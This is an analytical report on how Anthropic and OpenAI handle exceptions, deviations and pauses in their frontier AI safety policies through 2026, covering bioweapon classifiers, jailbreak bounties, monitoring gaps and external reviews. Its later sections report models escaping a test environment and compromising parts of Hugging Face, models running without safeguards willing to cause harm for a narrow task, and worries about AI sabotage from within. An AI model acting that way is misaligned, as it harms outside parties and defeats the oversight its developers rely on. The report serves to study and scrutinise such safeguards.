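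This was a precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as over a threshold because it cannot rule that out. Anthropic's accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, described the decision as proactive and said that the company's policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. The policy was in fact stricter, because it required Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This rule is fail-closed with respect to missing evidence, so a developer gains nothing by leaving its tests unfinished.

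Anthropic reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 safeguards if further tests showed that it was below the threshold. It gave no date for finishing the tests, but this is less worrying than an exception with no end date, because the stricter safeguards stay in place in the meantime.

### What the ASL-3 safeguards covered

The main protection against misuse was a set of real-time classifiers, which were themselves language models. To train them, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that could be legitimate but were relevant to weapons. It generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to block the harmful ones.

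Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. It reasoned that someone building a weapon would need help with many difficult steps over a long time, so a trick that works once, or that yields a single commonly available fact such as the formula for sarin, would be of limited use. The classifiers often blocked such facts anyway, but Anthropic did not promise that they would.

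Other measures were meant to catch what the classifiers missed. Anthropic used slower, more accurate monitoring to look for harmful exchanges after they had happened. A bug bounty programme paid outside researchers to report universal jailbreaks, and specialist firms watched public forums and black markets for new ones. Before launch, the bounty programme and other adversarial tests found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported finding remedies for them.

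When someone found a new jailbreak, Anthropic aimed to strengthen the classifiers against it within days to weeks, depending on the severity. Airlines may fly with a broken instrument for a comparable period. Whether the delay is short enough depends on how much an attacker could learn before the fix. Anthropic's claim that weapons work needs long and repeated help is therefore also its main reason for accepting the delay.

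The threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but at first the classifiers covered only biological ones. While Anthropic evaluated whether to extend them to some of the others, Opus 4 still had the ASL-2 protections for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic considered that its measures together met the standard, but readers of the activation report had limited means of checking this because the company withheld the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging misuse.

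Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. The most unusual one, still preliminary in May 2025, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights are big files, so under this limit a thief would have to copy them slowly enough for someone to notice. Anthropic also allowed only approved programs to run on employees' computers and tightened its review of changes to important code. About 5.2 percent of its staff worked on security or closely related tasks, near the low end of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need.

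An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expired automatically, so nobody had to remember to withdraw it. This is the clearest expiry rule among the ASL-3 safeguards.

The company had no comparable public rule for exceptions to the security controls themselves. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, which shows that such exceptions existed. It also planned to better measure whether staff were resolving them on time. Any organisation that introduces more than 100 controls will probably have some that do not yet work everywhere, but Anthropic did not disclose how many exceptions there were, which controls they affected or who had approved them. Without these details, an outsider cannot tell a few harmless delays from a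 serious weakness.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its 2026 review of the earlier policy, Anthropic counted ASL-3 as a success. It reported that the standard had proved feasible and that the need to comply had led it to develop more accurate classifiers, which it has continued to improve. This is the company's own assessment, but it supports the view that a firm requirement can get a safeguard built on time.

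### Vetted users and their exemptions

Some biologists have good reasons to ask questions that the classifiers block. In 2023 Anthropic gave the example of cancer researchers, who might need model abilities that could also do harm. It said it might give a small group of vetted users access if it could do so safely.

Under later versions of the policy, Anthropic could share a model with reduced safeguards if other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". These could include vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and an incident response plan. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic called the vetting process a "compensating control". It intended to assess how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial the partner's use of the model would be.

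Under the system that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4, organisations with which it already had a relationship could be exempted from certain classifier actions. Anthropic first checked that an organisation was legitimate, had basic security and had followed the usage policy in the past. Approved users remained subject to monitoring, and Anthropic could switch the classifiers back on if it saw signs of misuse or if a user went beyond the agreed purpose.

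This is a reasonable way to limit an exception, because it is narrow and the company can reverse it quickly. However, it replaces a safeguard that acts before the model answers with one that may act afterwards. If someone steals an approved researcher's login, the vetting offers little protection, and the monitoring has to catch the thief. Anthropic did not publish the number of exempt organisations or commit to an expiry date for each exemption. A partner whose security deteriorated could therefore keep its access until somebody noticed.

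### The insider amendment of 14 May 2025

Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it launched Opus 4. Under version 2.0, Anthropic committed to addressing most insider risk and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

The new definition of "sophisticated" depended on access rather than skill. An insider counted as sophisticated if they had permanent access to systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access, but it no longer covered those best placed to steal a model.

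Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two capability thresholds that required ASL-3 security. At the weapons threshold, Anthropic said the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without protections, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The few employees capable of stealing the weights added little to that risk. The other threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. For these models, the company was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from within, which does not require stealing the weights.

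Anthropic's activation report weakens the first argument. In it, Anthropic warned that stolen weights would let attackers run the model without monitoring or safeguards, giving them the long, unrestricted access that its weapons scenarios require. The argument is consistent with this warning only if insider theft, though dangerous, is very unlikely. That likelihood depends on how many employees had access, which Anthropic did not publish, and on how well other controls restrained them.

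Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, criticised the change in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* the day after the launch. Greenblatt suspected that a large share of technical staff might count as sophisticated insiders. Criminal groups, which the standard still covered, often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company with weak protection against insiders may also be vulnerable to these groups. The requirement for a second person's approval partly addresses this. Greenblatt also disputed the reasoning about automated research, because a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own work.

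The more serious charge was that Anthropic had lowered the standard to fit the security it had. Greenblatt asked why the company would change the requirement at the last minute if it already met the old one. If Anthropic had decided before 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, it might have breached its own policy. Greenblatt acknowledged that there were possible innocent explanations. Temporary measures might have met the old standard but cost too much to keep, or Anthropic might have decided about the model only after the amendment. The activation report does not give the date of that decision or explain the timing of the change, so the alleged breach remains unproven.

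The complaint about timing is easier to support. A company may learn more about a risk as a launch approaches, and it can be right to drop a requirement that turns out to be unnecessary. But outsiders who first see the change a week before it matters cannot tell whether the company made it for that reason or for convenience. Anthropic had promised to publish amendments before they took effect, and its board had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy set no minimum notice period. Even a few weeks for comment would have let critics raise these objections while the company could still act on them.

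Under its own rules, Anthropic could also have kept the old standard and used an interim measure, if controls on employees with access were the only part missing. It would then still have had to meet the original requirement. The amendment ended that obligation, and Anthropic replaced it with a statement in its announcement that it would keep improving its protection against "more sophisticated insider threats". In its version history, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision".

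The journalist Garrison Lovely made a related charge in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, arguing that the company had released an ASL-3 model without keeping its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 first. This is only partly right. By then Anthropic had defined a higher weapons threshold that it expected to require ASL-4 safeguards, but it had left the safeguards for a later update. It had also withdrawn the general promise on 31 March 2025, because it no longer thought that dangerous capabilities came in neat levels. The policy's changelog recorded the withdrawal, but the summary on the company's website mentioned only the commitment that replaced it.

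### The marginal-risk footnote

In version 2.0, Anthropic also reversed its 2023 position on competitors. It wrote in a footnote, kept in version 2.2, that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would publicly acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

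This is a marginal-risk argument, and it is much broader than the emergency clause of 2023. The other developer no longer had to be a rogue state, catastrophe no longer had to be imminent, and Anthropic no longer had to show that a less protected model would help defend anyone. Anthropic would judge for itself whether a rival's safeguards were equivalent, although it might know little about them.

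The size of the added risk depends on who would misuse the models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's unprotected model creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and that an unprotected Anthropic model would independently create another 1 percent. The combined chance is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99 percent, so Anthropic would almost double the risk. Anthropic would add little risk only if nearly everyone who succeeded with its model would also have succeeded with the rival's.

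That may be true only for a while. If the rival adds strong safeguards a month later, attackers will move to the model that still lacks them. An exception that depends on a competitor's conduct should end when that conduct changes, but the footnote did not oblige Anthropic to restore its own safeguards in that case, and it set no date for reviewing the decision.

GovAI calls the footnote an "escape clause" and points out that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Many readers still took the promise to pause as binding, and in GovAI's view the company failed to correct them. Anthropic did not cite the footnote in its published reasons for the insider amendment, which concerned only how an attack might happen. In its 2026 rewrite, the company moved the argument about competitors into the main text.

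## Anthropic's 2026 policy and the reporting of deviations

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise to pause when its safeguards fell behind its models, along with the clause on interim measures for late safeguards. The company now publishes a Risk Report describing its safeguards every three to six months and promises to disclose where it later departs from that description. It amended the new policy four times between April and July. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

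### One plan for the company and another for the industry

For each capability threshold, Anthropic now separately lists the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors and those it recommends to every frontier developer. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between Anthropic's own commitments and its recommendations for the industry widens as models become more dangerous. At the lowest threshold, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to protections at least as robust as its 2025 ASL-3 safeguards and expects to meet the industry recommendation too. At the highest threshold, which covers models that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, and controls that even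 a company's chief executive could not get around. Its own plan for that threshold consists of projects, such as experimental security research and central records of all critical AI development work, with no guarantee of how safe the result would be.

Anthropic also stopped listing the controls future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now asks for a strong argument, similar to a safety case. At the lowest weapons threshold, for example, a developer should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing its weights. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge the arguments.

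Under the 2025 policy, a developer that lacked a required safeguard had a visible shortfall, and someone had to approve a substitute. Where the 2026 policy requires only a strong argument, the developer can rewrite the argument to fit the safeguards it has, and it needs no exception. The ASL-3 minimum is the main part of the new policy under which a missing safeguard still requires an exception.

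### Amendments to the thresholds

Three of the four amendments changed when a threshold applies. In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers found this ambiguous, and version 3.1 specified that the progress of AI as a whole must double. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because it may not double progress.

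Anthropic illustrates the difference with effective compute. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

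Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Research could therefore be moving much faster than it would without AI and still not meet the threshold. Anthropic defines it this way because it wants to detect the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, which a steady overall pace does not indicate. The policy classes a model as "highly capable" only if it is over this threshold. That status triggers the commitments about competitors and makes external review compulsory if Anthropic has heavily redacted the Risk Report.

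Version 3.3, of May 2026, changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists. In August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models might give such teams significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same finding might have required wider protections.

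Anthropic explained that the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about. That may be right, since a model can speed up an expert's work without removing the main obstacle to a new weapon. But Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), its public list of safety goals, still used the older wording in October, promising wider protections once the company determines that its models could "significantly help" such teams. The two documents now have different triggers for the same safeguard.

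### The deviation rule

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in its Risk Report, or track and report "noteworthy changes and deviations". It generally reports these in the next report, which must explain how the deviations affected overall risk. The company should also try hard to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase the risk.

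The rule requires disclosure of deviations but lacks most of what an exception process needs. Nobody has to approve a deviation before it starts, name a substitute safeguard or set an end date. Risk Reports may be six months apart, and each may be up to 30 days out of date when published, so a deviation that begins just after one report's coverage date could stay out of public view for about seven months. By comparison, an airline that extends a repair deadline should tell its regulator within 24 hours.

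Oddly, the duty to avoid significantly more risk applies only to ongoing changes, so a temporary deviation may raise the risk considerably without breaching it. This makes some sense because a short gap gives attackers less time. But Anthropic does not define when a temporary deviation becomes an ongoing one, whereas aviation sets fixed limits for temporary faults.

A deviation complies with the policy if Anthropic reports it, so most breaches are procedural, such as a missing report or an undisclosed change. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. If a substantiated case involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell the board and may tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

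Anthropic came closer to a real exception in one of its Roadmap goals. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) records that the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow temporary internal use of a new model before the company had finished auditing the model's behaviour. Anthropic then had to complete the audit and seek a second approval "within a reasonable period of time". The arrangement had a named approver, a condition and a required end, but no fixed date for it. It was also lenient, because Anthropic wrote that the officer "usually will" give permission. The company retired the goal in October 2026, and the current Roadmap has no such clause.

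### Who accepts the residual risk

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead, which makes them the risk owners. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback afterwards.

The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only when a marginal-risk argument plays "a major role" in the decision. If Anthropic relies on such an argument while industry-wide risk is high, it must also compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, state the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. OpenAI also has a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards in response to a rival.

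Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role. If the chief executive and the officer decide, they can avoid the extra approval by giving other arguments more weight. Since April 2026, the Trust has had a partial remedy, as it can request an external review of any Risk Report. It had not done so by mid-August, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic's staff are another check, since they can object if the public version of a report is misleading. Version 3.4 weakened this check. All employees with regular clearance used to receive the full report, but the company now need only share it with 200 people, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some information about its risks is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

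### Three scenarios involving competitors

The rewritten policy still contains two promises to delay, both of which depend on what competitors are doing:

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it commits to | Delay required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will have one soon | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
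| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument for its safety | Matching or exceeding their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until Anthropic matches them |
| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

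Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where at least one competitor has weak safeguards, even though Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. Both promises also apply only to highly capable models, so a model that is dangerous because of its knowledge of weapons would not trigger them.

The burden of proof has also shifted. In 2025 Anthropic had to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise, so missing evidence led to stricter safeguards. Now it has to delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. The commitments are therefore fail-open in this respect. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it may pause in any circumstances, but this does not oblige it to pause.

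### Eleven months without bioweapon classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and describing the situation on 15 July, disclosed a serious gap in the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic pays contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers. The classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when the company first deployed the safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges.

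The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so exchanges that should have raised an alarm never reached a reviewer. The system was fail-open, and because a single fault disabled both the safeguard and its backup, a risk calculation that treated the two as independent would have put the risk far too low.

Anthropic did not have an adequate substitute in place either. For most of the period, its older policy allowed different safeguards for testing and for trusted users if access controls and monitoring together protected the model. But monitoring was off on these platforms, and outside vendors did the vetting. Anthropic found that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. Someone who wanted to misuse the models could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance in red-teaming,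 where testers deliberately try to obtain harmful answers.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

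The red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention because a malicious contractor could most easily have hidden there. Assuming the 30 transcripts reviewed were a random sample of the 378 flagged ones, the review would have had about a one in twenty chance of missing every harmful transcript even if there had been 34 of them. Reading all 378 would have removed this doubt with little extra work.

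Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that other, similar problems were more likely than it had thought. Anthropic had overlooked the contractor platforms in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, and it now rates the risk from its models at that time as "low" instead of "very low". The review helped estimate the harm but could not replace the missing protection. For the same reason, organisations cannot use compensating controls retroactively under the payment card standard.

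An approval procedure would not have prevented this deviation, because the people who should have requested approval did not know about it. A routine test that sends a forbidden request through every route to the model and checks that the classifier blocks it might have caught it. The disclosure rule did work in one respect, because Anthropic published embarrassing details that outsiders could hardly have discovered, although it did so about four months after closing the gap.

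### Other lapses in 2026

In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a second problem with the contractors. A few of them had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. This route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. The Next Web reported that Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

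In other cases Anthropic switched off safeguards on purpose. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) discusses two incidents during evaluations in which models ran without cybersecurity safeguards. Testers have good reason to do this, because they cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. The compensating control is then containment, which keeps the model from reaching real systems. In one of the incidents, Anthropic had deliberately given the model internet access. The company called the incidents a failure of operational security and blamed the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It strengthened its containment and monitoring and planned an independent review by METR.

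Disclosures of such incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from very low to low. Anthropic said that its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low, and that the change reflected uncertainty.

The August report also covered an unreleased system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, previously the company's strongest model. Anthropic used it internally although it had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Withholding the model from the public limits misuse by customers but does little to reduce the risk that a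 misaligned model sabotages work inside the company.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the part of the February report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how useful its models were. METR thought that the survey had too few participants and badly framed questions, and that Anthropic's argument overlooked how far AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which can matter in a small survey.

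The August report received two reviews from METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. For the full external reviews described in its policy, Anthropic promises not to restrict what reviewers publish, apart from confidential information. A right of veto would conflict with that promise, even if Anthropic never used it.

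For the section on automated research, METR had much broader access, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date the report describes. Disagreements about an early-warning threshold should be settled sooner.

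Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 review the section on misalignment, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review found the section largely faithful but one part more reassuring than the evidence justified. It also objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them without revising the section. A model from the same company is hardly an independent reviewer, but its objection points to a weakness of reporting by disclosure, since readers cannot assess a deviation that the company removes from the public version.

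### Roadmap dates as deadlines

The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains the dates that the deviation rule lacks. Anthropic calls its goals public targets, not hard commitments, and grades itself on them. It also says that it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it. Anthropic keeps the old versions in an archive, so anyone can compare the original date with the outcome:

| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
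|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic later decided against a follow-up goal |
| Complete the first phase of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved" |
| Check systematically that training fits Claude's Constitution, which describes how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, with some work less extensive than planned |
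| Find weaknesses in the weapons classifiers better than the bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic most clearly met the last goal. It built an automated system that attacked three generations of its biological weapons classifiers with the eight questions bounty participants had received, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic chose the test and judged the result, but it had set the criterion in advance.

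On 5 May, ten days before the target date, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its high-security environment by four and a half months so that it could put the staff and resources into more general security improvements. It may have been right about the priorities, and it published its reasons before it missed the date. But the postponement had no other consequences. Unlike an airline, which has to ground an aircraft with an overdue repair, Anthropic can miss a Roadmap date and continue training and releasing models.

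### The dispute over the pause commitment

Anthropic's main defence of the rewrite is that one careful company cannot make the industry safe by stopping alone. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, has pointed out that the primer already discussed an escape clause. One critic accepted Karnofsky's point but recalled that other Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what rivals did, and had said at most that the company would revise it as it learned more.

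In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, objects more broadly that he sees "almost no meaningful commitments" about decisions to release models, because Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides whether that argument is good. He can accept that nobody knows every red line in advance, but thinks it is a bad sign if a company cannot name any.

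This goes slightly too far. GovAI notes that Anthropic still commits to some measures whatever its competitors do, including classifiers, access controls and ASL-3 security for models that reach its weapons thresholds. The reaction to the contractor gap shows that these promises are meaningful. Above that level, however, Mowshowitz is largely right. At the threshold for automated research, GovAI's list of unilateral commitments contains the relevant Roadmap goals, which Anthropic can change or retire.

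Anthropic hopes the Roadmap will push the company to finish difficult safety work, as the ASL-3 requirement did. The comparison is doubtful because the ASL-3 requirement could stop Anthropic from training its next model, while the Roadmap relies on the embarrassment of missing a public date.

Mowshowitz also questioned the timing of the Risk Reports. The August report described the situation as it stood a month before publication. Mowshowitz would have accepted that delay a year earlier but now considers it long (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

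In November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for them. Anthropic did this even though it no longer had a general promise to hold back models. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the delay gives researchers six more weeks, and Amodei may extend it if progress is unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the aim was to let safety measures keep up with development.

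The delay supports Anthropic's claim that it would consider pausing even where its policy does not require it. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a less careful rival were about to overtake it. Anthropic also set the standard for the classifiers itself and will decide when they meet it. Amodei wants the law to go further. As a way to slow AI development, he prefers blocking new models until matching safeguards exist over limiting the computing power for AI research. Such a rule would be close to the one Anthropic removed from its own policy in February, but would also bind competitors.

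## OpenAI's Astra and the Critical cybersecurity threshold

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, OpenAI still had one in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version requires the company to stop developing a model at the highest level of danger until it has worked out what safeguards the model needs. No OpenAI model had reached that level. In August 2026, tests of an unreleased model, Astra, suggested that it could break into well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI stopped part of the work, wrote new requirements while other parts continued, and released the model 27 days after its first public warning.

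### High, Critical and the instruction to halt

Under the framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, while one at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

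A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-day flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about, and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

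For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls, protections against misuse before outside customers get access, and protections against misaligned behaviour before its own staff use the model on a large scale. An appendix gives several pages of examples. For a Critical model, the framework contains little more than an instruction to "halt further development" until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Even after specifying those standards, OpenAI must meet the separate requirement for adequate safeguards during development.

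OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The halt rule was therefore a placeholder, an if-then commitment that the company had yet to complete with a standard for handling Critical models. This is a sensible default, because a company that has not decided how to handle a dangerous model should not be building one. But the framework sets no minimum content for that standard and does not require anyone outside OpenAI to approve it, so the company can end the halt by writing a standard that suits it.

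### Who decides, and what a rival's release changes

The Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendations on two reports, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Leadership may also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision and the board can reverse it, but leadership can act on it without anyone's prior approval.

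The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

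These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which did not require the company to stay ahead of the rival. They are also partly self-correcting, because OpenAI has to improve its safeguards if the rival does. But the clause has no end date or review date. OpenAI did not invoke it in its August and September announcements about Astra, but the advisory group considers other companies' models in its ordinary assessments, so competitors can influence a decision without any public adjustment.

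### The Hugging Face incident

By the time OpenAI tested Astra's hacking skills, its models had already caused a serious incident, though Astra was not involved. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company disclosed that models had escaped from their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in turning known software flaws into working attacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not catch the intrusion when it happened.

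OpenAI had mainly monitored models that its staff were using and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. The contractor gap at Anthropic had a similar cause, since both companies protected the main route to their models and overlooked another. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that it had been applying to customers at the time, but not to its research environment, and concluded that they would have prevented the incident.

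The incident also showed why safeguards required only at release come too late for a model that can hack. Such a model can attack someone during a test if it has internet access, whereas a model that can advise on biological weapons does little harm before release unless it is stolen.

### From the first warning to the release

OpenAI announced its main decisions over four weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI decided or disclosed |
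|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and was pausing internal Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | It had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run (disclosed on 1 September) |
| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold, and its safeguards were sufficient for release |
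| 3 September | It released the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to selected organisations |

The first of these was a precautionary classification. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the White House and would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

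The connection between the two-week pause and the halt rule is uncertain. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, on the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra findings as reasons for slowing down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked the pause to the framework and reported OpenAI's statement to reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the pause had followed the incident and was used to harden its training systems. It did not say when the pause began or ended, so some or all of it may have come before the finding of 7 August.

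The hold on the largest run is better evidence that OpenAI was responding to Astra's abilities. This run was meant for future versions of the model, and OpenAI held it back longer while it set stricter conditions for the training environment.

### Why OpenAI placed Astra at Critical

The strongest evidence came from tests by OpenAI's own experts. They gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard research tools. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, it had chained several unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a second test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained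 full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model's memory of such flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recent flaws, in which Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

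Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. It found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it did not succeed against any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these failures to argue that Astra was below the Critical threshold, since the definition refers to hardened systems. It accepted the evidence from its own tests and chose the stricter classification.

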